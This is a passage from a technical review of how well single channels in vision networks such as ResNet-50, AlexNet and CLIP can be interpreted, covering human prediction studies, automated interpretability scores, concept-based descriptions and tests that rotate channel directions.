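
Feature visualisation starts from noise. Geirhos and colleagues modified a classifier to detect such synthetic input, so that optimising any class score produced only images of doughnuts. The modification lowered the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

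They used a simpler method in ResNet-50 that needed no classifier. They gave each of the 512 channels in an intermediate layer an extra unit whose bias was so negative that no photograph could activate it. The extreme activations reached during feature visualisation did activate the unit, which then determined what the image looked like. All 512 channels produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

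Nobody has reason to think that an ordinary ResNet-50 contains such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified GoogLeNet. They generated an image for each class score, passed it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third.

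Their conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images seems too strong. Borowski and colleagues' participants used feature visualisations to predict responses to photographs and did much better than chance, so these images must carry some relevant information. The comparison also used images made for class scores, not for channels inside the network, and similarity was highest in the layers nearest the output. Still, the comparison shows that a synthetic image can produce a high "cat" score through middle-layer activity that is very different from the activity a photograph of a cat produces.

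Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for input $x$, and suppose that feature visualisation works perfectly, so that we know the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. We want to predict $f(x)$ for a new image. If we always guess the midpoint, our error is at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

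They prove that no method of interpreting the visualisations can guarantee a smaller maximum error if all we know is that $f$ comes from a neural network. For any such function there is another with the same extremes that behaves differently elsewhere, and we can't tell from the visualisations which one we have. We can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

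The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with people's 82% accuracy in practice. Trained networks may be much easier to predict than the functions in the proof. Still, the same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside photographs and other methods.

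### Nine models and no gain from scale

Larger networks might have channels that are easier to understand, because when a network has more channels, fewer features have to share one. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by running the two-choice task on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

Three of the nine models were versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary ImageNet training, one was trained to be robust to small adversarial changes in the image, and one was the image half of a CLIP model, trained on 400 million images with text. The researchers tested 84 units in each of the nine models, which in the convolutional networks were channels, and 30 people on Mechanical Turk judged each unit. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 76,000 responses.

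With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet. Models with more parameters or more training images did no better. The study was sized to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

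Photographs were also more useful than feature visualisations in every model where the researchers compared them. Robust training made ResNet-50's visualisations considerably more helpful, though still far less helpful than photographs. The improvement fits the idea that the visualisations contain misleading adversarial patterns without robust training.

The ResNet-50 result is not specifically about the final layer, and the sample may contain no channels from it. Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer at random and then a channel from that layer, so that the wide late layers would not dominate. They drew from convolutions, normalisation layers and the outputs of residual blocks. ResNet-50 has 52 convolutions after the first, about as many normalisation layers, and 16 block outputs. If all of these were eligible, the final layer was one of about 120, and 84 draws would include it 0.7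 times on average.

In most of the models, including the ImageNet ResNet-50, a layer's depth had little relation to how well people did, so we can't use depth to estimate the final layer's score. The exceptions were the two CLIP models (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), whose later layers were clearly easier to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets makes later layers easier to predict and early ones harder. But CLIP training also uses text, which ImageNet training does not, and this comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of dataset size.

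### Less extreme test images

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task. For each channel, the researchers took the 180 most activating of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as possible references and the next 20 as test images, and did the same with the least activating images. They then repeated the experiment with less extreme test images on the ordinary and CLIP versions of ResNet-50. The strongly activating test images now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the channel's activations, while the reference images stayed at the extremes.

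Performance with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. Performance with feature visualisations was already close to chance at the 99th, and the researchers did not test visualisations on anything harder. Channels that people found easy in the original task did not reliably hold up better than others, so a high score on that task does not reliably show that people understand a channel's ordinary activity.

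About 12,800 ImageNet training images activate a channel more than an image at the 99th percentile does. That is as many images as ten classes contain, since each class has roughly 1,280. The 200 images that activate the channel most could easily come from a single class.

This makes the drop harder to interpret. Suppose a channel detects Dalmatians perfectly, and Dalmatians appear in only one ImageNet class. They would make up about 0.1% of the images, so a test image from the 99th percentile would not contain one. Reference images of Dalmatians would not help people choose between two images without any, so people would do badly even though the channel stands for exactly one concept. They should do better with a wheel detector, since wheels appear in many classes. The drop therefore has at least two possible explanations. A channel may respond to other things at moderate strength, or its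 concept may be too rare to appear in the test images.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection. If a unit's strong and moderate activations formed separate peaks in its distribution, they might reflect different kinds of behaviour, and it would be unfair to test one with examples of the other. In 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, each distribution had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They take this as a sign that the easy and hard test images belong to the same kind of behaviour. But a channel with a smooth distribution could still respond to a mixture of contents, such as strongly to cats and half as strongly to cars, if the variation within each group were large enough to hide any gap between them.

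In either case, people who have seen only a channel's top-activating images can't reliably predict its response to photographs that activate it less strongly, and these weaker responses can also contribute to class scores.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

The 2023 experiments cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units. To test whole networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look, and called the resulting score the Machine Interpretability Score (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024).

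Let $E^+$ be the strong reference photographs for a channel, $E^-$ the weak ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test photographs. The similarity of a test image $q$ to a set $E$ is its average similarity to the images in that set:

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e).$$

Here $f$ is DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers adjusted it to match human judgements of which images look alike. The next step is to calculate how much more each test image resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

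$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-).$$

The larger $\Delta_+$ is compared with $\Delta_-$, the easier the choice should be. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly, and the channel's score is the average over $N=20$ trials:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

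The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted it to human results for 5% of the units from the 2023 study and report a value of 0.16. They must have divided by this value rather than multiplied by it, unless they also rescaled the similarities. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not give a score above 0.66, and they report scores of 0.99.

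Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references, and the other three averages are each 0.2. Then $\Delta_+=0.4$ and $\Delta_-=0$. Dividing 0.4 by 0.16 gives 2.5, and $\sigma(2.5)\approx0.92$, so the formula predicts that people will be right 92% of the time.

Across the units in the 2023 study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human performance. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on about 30 answers. With LPIPS, an older similarity measure, the correlation was only about 0.5.

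The researchers then tested the score's predictions on new channels. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested channels with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. In ResNet-50, the highest-scoring channels had an average score of 0.99 and the lowest-scoring an average of 0.59. People did best on the highest-scoring channels, worst on the lowest-scoring, and in between on the randomly chosen ones from the earlier study. ResNet-50's average of 80% therefore includes channels whose extremes people can tell apart almost perfectly and others where they do little better than guessing.

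Because they didn't have to pay participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst units. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

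Deeper and wider layers tended to score higher. Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of a network's depth, then rose until the last tenth, where they fell again. When convolutional and linear layers were averaged in groups, their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with depth and 0.94 with width. For individual layers, the correlations were about 0.4 and 0.26, so depth and width are fairly weak predictors of a single layer's score.

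ResNet-50's final layer is as wide as any in the network, which should raise its scores, but it is also in the last tenth of the network, where scores drop. These trends aren't enough to predict how its 2,048 channels would score, so someone would have to score them directly.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy continued to improve. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. Three of their examples are filters from the network's last convolution. After one epoch, the images that most activated each filter shared an obvious visual feature, but by the end of training what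 they shared was less clear. However, they chose these examples because their scores dropped a lot, and each filter's output is only what the last block adds to a channel.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

If people predict a channel's responses better than chance, its strongest images must share something visible that its weakest ones lack, and the pattern must extend to new photographs. People did so for most of the channels in these studies, but this result is far from showing that each channel encodes a single concept.

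A polysemantic channel can easily pass the test. Suppose a channel responds equally to cat faces and car fronts, and five of its nine strong reference images show cats and four show cars. If one test photograph shows a cat and the other shows neither a cat nor a car, anyone can pick the right one. The participant only has to match the photograph to some of the references, so the nine don't all need to show the same thing.

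The machine score is only slightly lower for such a channel. With the same invented similarities as before, 0.6 for images of the same kind and 0.2 for all others, the cat photograph's average similarity to the strong references is $(5\times0.6+4\times0.2)/9\approx0.42$, and the predicted success rate falls from 92% to 80%. Real channels often score 80%, so we can't tell from a score at that level whether a channel mixes two clear concepts or responds to one vague one.

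The images may also share something much simpler than a concept such as "wheel". The ResNet-50 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed had an average machine score above chance even before training, when its weights were random and it could not have learned any concepts. The researchers found that its channels' extreme images depended heavily on colour, which is enough to match a bluish test photograph to bluish references. No participants judged these untrained channels, but the result suggests that 50% is not a sufficient baseline on its own. Measuring how far a trained channel's score exceeds an untrained one's would be more informative.

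SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) is designed to separate some of these cases. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn a channel's top-activating images into vectors that represent their content. Its clarity measure is high when the vectors are all similar, and its polysemanticity measure is high when the images fall into groups with clearly different content. A ResNet channel for cat faces and car fronts should therefore have low clarity and high polysemanticity, whereas the two-choice task gives only one number. Both measures still depend on which images have similar CLIP vectors, and they cover only top-activating images.

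All these experiments also assume that the channel is the right thing to study. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 study. They argue that above-chance performance makes the assumption reasonable, but accept that it doesn't rule out a code spread over many channels. Neither they nor Borowski and colleagues gave participants the same task for random directions in the same layer, so there is no such baseline to compare with the 80%.

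## Close studies of single channels, clear and mixed

The two-choice task gives one number per channel. A slower approach is to collect everything that activates a single channel, including drawings, printed words and images that activate it only moderately. This approach produced the most striking evidence that single channels can stand for concepts. The evidence came from the last layer of a residual network, but that network was not trained on class labels.

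### Spider-Man in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image half of CLIP, mainly in RN50x4, a version built on an enlarged ResNet-50. They focused on the roughly 2,560 channels of its last convolutional layer. Channel 244 responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the printed word "spider". They compare it with a person-detecting channel in InceptionV1, which responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

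They call channels like 244 multimodal and compare them with neurons in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her, and to her written name.

Channel 244 also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so "Spider-Man" is too narrow a label. Anyone who knows the comics will see a single theme, but someone who had never heard of Spider-Man might see spiders and a man in a red suit and call the channel polysemantic. Goh and colleagues think of such channels as responding to a topic, meaning a group of things that tend to come up together in text.

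CLIP's training favors channels like this. It adjusts an image network and a text network together so that each image from the internet scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of other images. A photograph of a man in costume, a comic-book cover and a poster showing only the name might all have captions that mention Spider-Man, so a channel that responds to all three is useful. Such a channel would be of little use to an ImageNet classifier, because ImageNet training assigns each photograph one of 1,000 labels and treats the labels as unrelated. Goh and colleagues found similar features in an experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict text instead of matching it to images, which suggests that learning from text matters more than the matching task.

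Feucht and Bau (2024) make a similar point about CLIP's training in *Neuron Interpretation*, although Feucht is still surprised that one channel can carry such an abstract feature. She is more sceptical of the comparison with the brain, because one of the neuroscientists behind the 2005 study has since come to doubt that line of work.

The Spider-Man channel was hand-picked, but Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 channels from the same layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64–88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several things that each made sense separately, and 6% were unclear. These judgements relied on feature visualisations, top-activating images and the printed words that activated each channel most, so they apply mostly to the channels' strongest responses.

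For a few channels, they divided the full range of activations into equal intervals, sampled images from each, and labelled the images without seeing how strongly each one activated the channel. One of these channels responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to him. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less strongly. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced clearly negative values, which the ReLU turns into zeros.

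Another channel, named "East Africa", responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. The name is approximate, because the word that activates the channel most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The channel's moderate responses, which are far more common, were mostly to images related to people's ethnicity. Both kinds of image relate to a region, so the channel isn't obviously polysemantic. But someone who saw only its top images would conclude that it detects national symbols, which doesn't describe most of its activity.

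Some of the polysemantic channels in CLIP combine things that share little more than spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these channels "conjoined" and suggest that the network may have failed to distinguish the printed words early in training and then kept their meanings in one channel. They haven't ruled out coincidence.

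Studying channels also led to some correct predictions about CLIP's behaviour. A channel that responds to piggy banks also responds to the string "$$$", and one that responds to waste containers and necklaces also responds to the word "trash". Goh and colleagues therefore overlaid these words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in eight places on each. Adding "trash" changed the answer of a classifier built on CLIP's features to "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, and adding "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4%. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching images because it shows that the text affects the output, but it doesn't show how much of the effect goes through the channel that suggested the experiment.

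Many things that CLIP recognises have no channel of their own. Goh and colleagues say this is true of the vast majority of people it can identify, whom it represents with combinations of channels. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco channel, and the concept didn't seem to break down into channels for "California" and "city" either.

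### What it takes to identify a channel

CLIP's channels are easy to name because people, places and brands already have names. Olah and colleagues make a more general case for understandable channels using InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier without skip connections. Their most thorough example is a family of channels in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They give seven kinds of evidence:

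1. Images synthesised to activate one of these channels contain curves.
2. Photographs that activate it strongly show curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately tend to show less perfect curves or slightly different angles.
3. Artificial curves activate it only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. As a researcher rotates an image, the channel's response fades and the channel for the next angle begins to respond.
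5. The weights from earlier channels form a pattern that would detect a curve.
6. The later channels that use it respond to things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights set by hand to detect curves produce a channel that behaves much like the original.

The second kind of evidence covers moderate responses, which most studies of single channels leave out. Olah and colleagues accept that their curve detectors might respond to something other than curves, but such cases would have to be rare or weak. They also report what they call anecdotal evidence of curve detectors in other networks, including a version of ResNet-50.

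Edges and curves are easier to test than the features in later layers. For a later-layer channel that responds to dog heads at any angle, Olah and colleagues rely more on visualisations, photographs and the connections between channels, because the other tests take much more work. A researcher could render a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for every channel in ResNet-50's final layer. The sixth kind of evidence would be easy to collect there, because only the readout uses those channels, and its weights show which class scores each channel raises or lowers.

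The same study contains some of the clearest examples of mixing. The InceptionV1 channel that responds to cat faces and car fronts also responds to cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the channel detects a single shape, such as one shared by cat eyes and headlights, because the synthetic images contain whole cat faces with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a feature common to all three.

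Another channel responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of the region it covers and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. The network mixes cars and dogs after it has already separated them, which suggests that the mixing serves some purpose, such as using fewer channels.

Mixed channels make a network much harder to follow. If a channel with five meanings feeds into another channel with five meanings, a single weight connects 25 pairs of meanings. In a final layer, each weight connects a channel to one class score, so the same channel would give only five pairs. Still, if a channel responds to both cats and cars and has a positive weight for "tabby cat", every car will raise the tabby score unless other channels compensate.

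### One pattern at two sizes

Top-activating images can look mixed even when a channel responds to a single pattern. The two-size channels that Longon found in ResNet-18 in 2025 are an example. To identify them, he synthesised one image, $x_h$, to activate a channel's incoming value $h_k$ and another, $x_F$, to activate the block's own output $F_k$. He then cropped $x_h$ to its central half and enlarged it to the original size, which doubled the size of the pattern. The summed channel $a_k$ counted as scale-invariant if it met two conditions:

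$$F_k(\text{enlarged } x_h) > \max(0, F_k(x_h)), \qquad \frac{2}{3} < \frac{a_k(x_h)}{a_k(x_F)} < \frac{3}{2}.$$

The first condition means that the block's own output responds more to the larger version of the pattern. The second means that the summed channel responds about equally to both images.

In two middle blocks, about 18% of the channels met both conditions (23 of 128 in one and 46 of 256 in the other). A few channels in two other blocks also did, but none in the last stage. When Longon replaced the activity of the scale-invariant channels with their average values, accuracy on enlarged images consistently fell slightly more than he would have expected from replacing random channels.

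No channel in the last block could have met the second condition, since Longon had earlier measured that ratio at below 0.25 for all of them. A final channel might still respond to the same pattern at several sizes, because the last block can build on channels that already do. Longon's conditions would miss this, since they cover only invariance that the addition itself creates. He also used only synthetic images for them, and leaves a proper test with photographs to later work.

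### How much the strongest responses matter

The most direct evidence about ResNet-50's final layer comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are) changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Let $I_k(x)$ be the combined change for image $x$ when channel $k$ is missing. They ranked the $N$ images by how strongly they activated the channel and calculated how much of the total change came from the top fraction $\beta$:

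$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the change. The averages for the last stage of ResNet-50 were:

| Images, from the strongest activation down | Share of the channel's total effect | Effect per image compared with the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.3% | 11 times |
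| Top 100 (0.2%) | 2% | 10 times |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 14% | 7 times |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 39% | 4 times |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 85% | 1.7 times |

Each of the top images matters much more than an average one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the channel's total effect. Suppose a channel has a weight of 1 for some class, and we run 10,000 images through the network. Twenty images give the channel an average activation of 5, another 2,000 give it 0.5, and the rest give it 0. Setting the channel to zero lowers the class score by 5 for each of the 20 images, or 100 points in total. It lowers the score by 0.5 for each of the 2,000, which adds up to 1,000 points, so the top 20 images account for about 9% of the total change.

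The strong images may matter even less for accuracy. If the correct class leads by 8 points in a strong image, it still wins after losing 5, but if it leads by 0.3 in a moderate image, losing 0.5 changes the answer.

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that an explanation based only on the top images covers a very small part of what a channel does. This seems right, but their measure adds up absolute changes, so it counts small changes in either direction across thousands of images. Some of these changes may be closer to noise than to a second meaning. The table shows where a channel's effect comes from, but we still need to look at the images to find out whether the moderate responses have different content.

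They divided the range from zero to a channel's maximum activation into eight equal intervals and plotted which ImageNet classes and broader categories appeared in each. Final-layer channel 140 responded to birds across the whole range, but the kinds of birds varied with the activation level. Channel 136 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that described only the images that activated it most missed its response to these animals.

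Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as two separate roles of the channel. They may be right, but ImageNet has classes for huskies, malamutes and dog sleds, and many photographs in those classes contain snow. Comparing the channel's responses to dogs on snow and to dogs on grass would help settle this.

### Describing a channel with a weighted list

A single label can't describe a channel that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each channel with a short list of concepts and a weight for each. They predict its average activation on image $x$ as

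$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image. For example, a channel might have a weight of 2 for snow and 0.5 for dogs. If a ski slope has probabilities of 0.9 for snow and 0 for dogs, the prediction is 1.8. If a dog on a sofa has probabilities of 0 and 0.9, it is 0.45.

To estimate the probabilities, they used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with a vocabulary of 8,438 concepts. They then chose up to ten concepts per channel, adding another only if it clearly improved the predictions. The average for ResNet-50's final channels was 4.7. Related concepts such as "snow", "ski" and "alp" count separately, so this average doesn't mean that a typical channel has almost five unrelated meanings.

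Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions on 10,000 images that they had not used to choose the concepts. A second, larger SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present, and the formula turned these estimates into predicted activations. Oikarinen and Weng measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They also replaced the real activations in the network with the predictions and calculated how much of the channel's effect on the loss this preserved. On this second measure, a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the channel's average scores 0.

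| Description of ResNet-50's final channels | Correlation | Effect preserved |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted list, using ImageNet labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted list, using SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the first three methods, which are meant to describe a channel's strongest responses. But even the best descriptions, with a correlation of 0.38, account for only about 14% of the variation in activity.

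The scores in the last column may reflect the same errors as the correlations, though they look much worse. With a correlation of $r$, the typical error is about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from always predicting the average. If errors in the loss are proportional to errors in activation, the expected score is $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This gives 0.044 for the fourth row and 0.074 for the fifth, almost exactly what Oikarinen and Weng measured. So the low scores are probably not separate evidence that the descriptions miss what the network uses most.

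They suggest three reasons why the predictions are poor: the channels may have no simple meaning, the descriptions may be inadequate, or the model that estimates the concepts may make mistakes. The choice of model matters, because the best correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30 when they replaced the second SigLIP model with a version of CLIP. But the same method predicted some units in a vision transformer, a different kind of network, with correlations above 0.9, and predicted none comparably well in convolutional networks. The method can therefore describe units with simple meanings very well, which supports their view that much of the difficulty lies in the channels themselves.

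In ResNet-50, the final layer was the easiest to describe. The average correlations for the four stages were 0.23, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.38. However, the method ignores where in the image a channel is active, which puts the earlier layers at a disadvantage.

### A Monarch channel that misses most Monarchs

If a channel detects an object, we can measure how many examples of that object it misses and how often it responds to something else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained…*. They mainly studied AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly, and did not test any residual networks.

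They started with two measures from earlier work. Precision is the share of a unit's 60 top-activating images that belong to the same class. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues had used a similar measure, based on human labels, and called a unit an object detector if it scored above 0.75. Class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares a unit's average activation for one class, $\mu_A$, with its average for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

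$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

One unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer scored 0.98 on precision and 0.92 on class selectivity for Monarch butterflies. By either measure, it looks like a Monarch detector. Other measures give a different impression of the same unit:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 top-activating images | 59 of 60 |
| Average activation for Monarchs compared with other images | About 24 times as high |
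| Share of all 1,241 Monarchs that are among those 60 images | 5% |
| Monarchs that don't activate the unit at all | 72 (6%) |

The top-activating images leave out the 95% of Monarchs that fall outside the top 60. Class selectivity is misleading because most images don't activate this unit at all, so the average activation for other classes stays low even if thousands of their images activate it strongly. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. Of these, 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all the layers, at most 8% of a class's images activated any given unit more strongly than every image from the other classes did.

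A lower threshold includes more Monarch images but also more images of other things. To separate a class from other images, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of the class above it minus the share of other images above it. They report that the largest difference for this unit was 0.82, but that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

That figure reflects how rare Monarchs are, at only 0.17% of the images, more than how selective the unit is. Suppose 90% of the Monarch images and 8% of the others exceed a threshold, which also gives a difference of 0.82. About 1,100 Monarch images would then be above the threshold, along with nearly 58,000 others, so 98% of the responses would be false alarms. Yet an image above the threshold would be about 11 times as likely to show a Monarch as an image picked at random. A unit like this is a poor detector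 alone, but it provides useful evidence to a later layer that combines many units.

For each unit, Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers 100 images generated to activate it and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Shared colours, shapes and textures didn't count. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Even when people agreed on an object, it often didn't match the other measures. For example, volunteers saw dogs in the images for one channel, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

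The 4.3% figure is far below the 76% that Bau and colleagues found interpretable in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the studies tested units. Bau and colleagues used real photographs and accepted descriptions of textures and colours, whereas Gale and colleagues used synthetic images and accepted only concrete things. Gale and colleagues' test was also so strict that only 59.3% of AlexNet's output units passed, even though each is trained to represent a named category.

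### Selected examples and broad responses

The Spider-Man channel, the cat-and-car channel and the Monarch unit became examples because they were striking, so they show that such channels exist but not how common they are. Larger samples are more informative, but their results depend heavily on what counts as a clear channel. Goh and colleagues looked mainly at strong responses in CLIP and judged 76% of the channels they sampled interpretable. Mu and Andreas found a meaningful combination of concepts in 69% of the channels they sampled from a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The weighted lists for ResNet-50's final layer measure how well concepts predict each channel's activity, but they don't sort the channels into clear and mixed ones.

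Gale and colleagues have good reason to reject the name "object detector" for units that miss most examples of the object. They also looked at three units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors, and none reached a precision of 0.75 either. But all these measures use ImageNet classes as the standard, and a channel can stand for something that isn't a class. Suppose a channel responds perfectly to wheels, and wheels are equally common in 40 classes. Its 60 top-activating images would include only one or two from a typical class, so its precision would be far below 0.75 even though all 60 images showed a wheel.

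## Whether channel directions are special

Researchers found the snow, Monarch and Spider-Man channels because they were looking at channels. If random weighted sums of all the channels respond to recognisable things as often as single channels do, these examples are evidence about the layer but not about channels in particular.

In a 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units of a hidden layer with the images that scored highest on random weighted sums of those units. The two sets of images looked equally meaningful, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies mostly in the space of activations as a whole, not in its individual units.

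Bau and colleagues started from the default assumption that a layer's channels are no more likely to match human concepts than random directions are, and they tested it with Network Dissection in 2017. If the assumption is right, replacing the channels with random directions may change which concepts the layer detects, but should not change how many.

### Rotating AlexNet's channels

They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position, this layer produces a list of 256 activations, $f(x)$. Bau and colleagues drew a rotation matrix $Q$ uniformly at random and replaced the list with $Qf(x)$, so that each of the 256 new values was a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, and the transposed matrix $Q^\top$ undoes it exactly. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, we can build a version that undoes the rotation before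 doing anything else:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The rotated version gives every image the same class scores as the original network, but its rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors (distinct concepts that at least one channel matches). The original channels therefore matched about five times as many concepts as 256 random directions that carried the same information.

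Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations. Any rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. The fractional rotation $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its angle, so $\alpha=0$ leaves the channels unchanged and $\alpha=1$ is the full rotation. The number of detectors decreased as $\alpha$ increased. This makes sense if the channels line up with concepts, because after a small turn each new direction is still close to an old channel.

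Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to it having more at the start.

They also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activity without being given the rotation. They froze the convolutional part of the Places365 AlexNet, gave the three layers after it new random weights, and retrained those layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones. Accuracy is therefore almost no help in telling whether a layer's channels match concepts.

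The rotated AlexNet also shows why polysemantic channels alone are not evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can make units polysemantic even when the directions that carry the features remain at right angles to one another.

### Why the two tests disagree

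Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few top-scoring images for each direction, whereas Network Dissection scores a direction over a whole labelled dataset. Similar images produce similar activity across a layer, so when one image scores highest along a random direction, others like it will often score highly too. The top few images may therefore share something whichever direction we choose.

Suppose every channel in a layer is a perfect detector. Each concept covers 1% of all pixels, and each channel fires on 0.5% of pixels, all of them inside its concept. Every channel then has an IoU of 0.5. A mixed direction that also fires on 0.5% of pixels, split equally among nine concepts, overlaps each concept on about 0.056% of all pixels. Its IoU with each is $0.056/(1.5-0.056)\approx0.038$, just below the threshold of 0.04, so it doesn't count as a detector for any of them. But if one of these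 concepts, say dogs, activates the direction slightly more strongly than the others, the ten images that activate it most could all show dogs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best channels for several concepts with the best directions for the same concepts after a random rotation. For heads, the top images of the rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the channel's. For most of the concepts they show, the channel had both more consistent top images and a higher IoU.

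Network Dissection is the better of the two tests because it covers far more images and doesn't depend on someone's impression of them. But it uses only the top 0.5% of activations, so it can't show whether channels also match human concepts better than random directions do at moderate activation strength.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. Fong and Vedaldi found that a learned combination of AlexNet's channels usually detects a concept at least as well as the best single channel. This is consistent with the rotation result, because they fitted each combination to its concept, whereas a random rotation isn't fitted to any. Channels can detect concepts much better than random directions do and still be worse than the best directions.

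### What the ReLU allows

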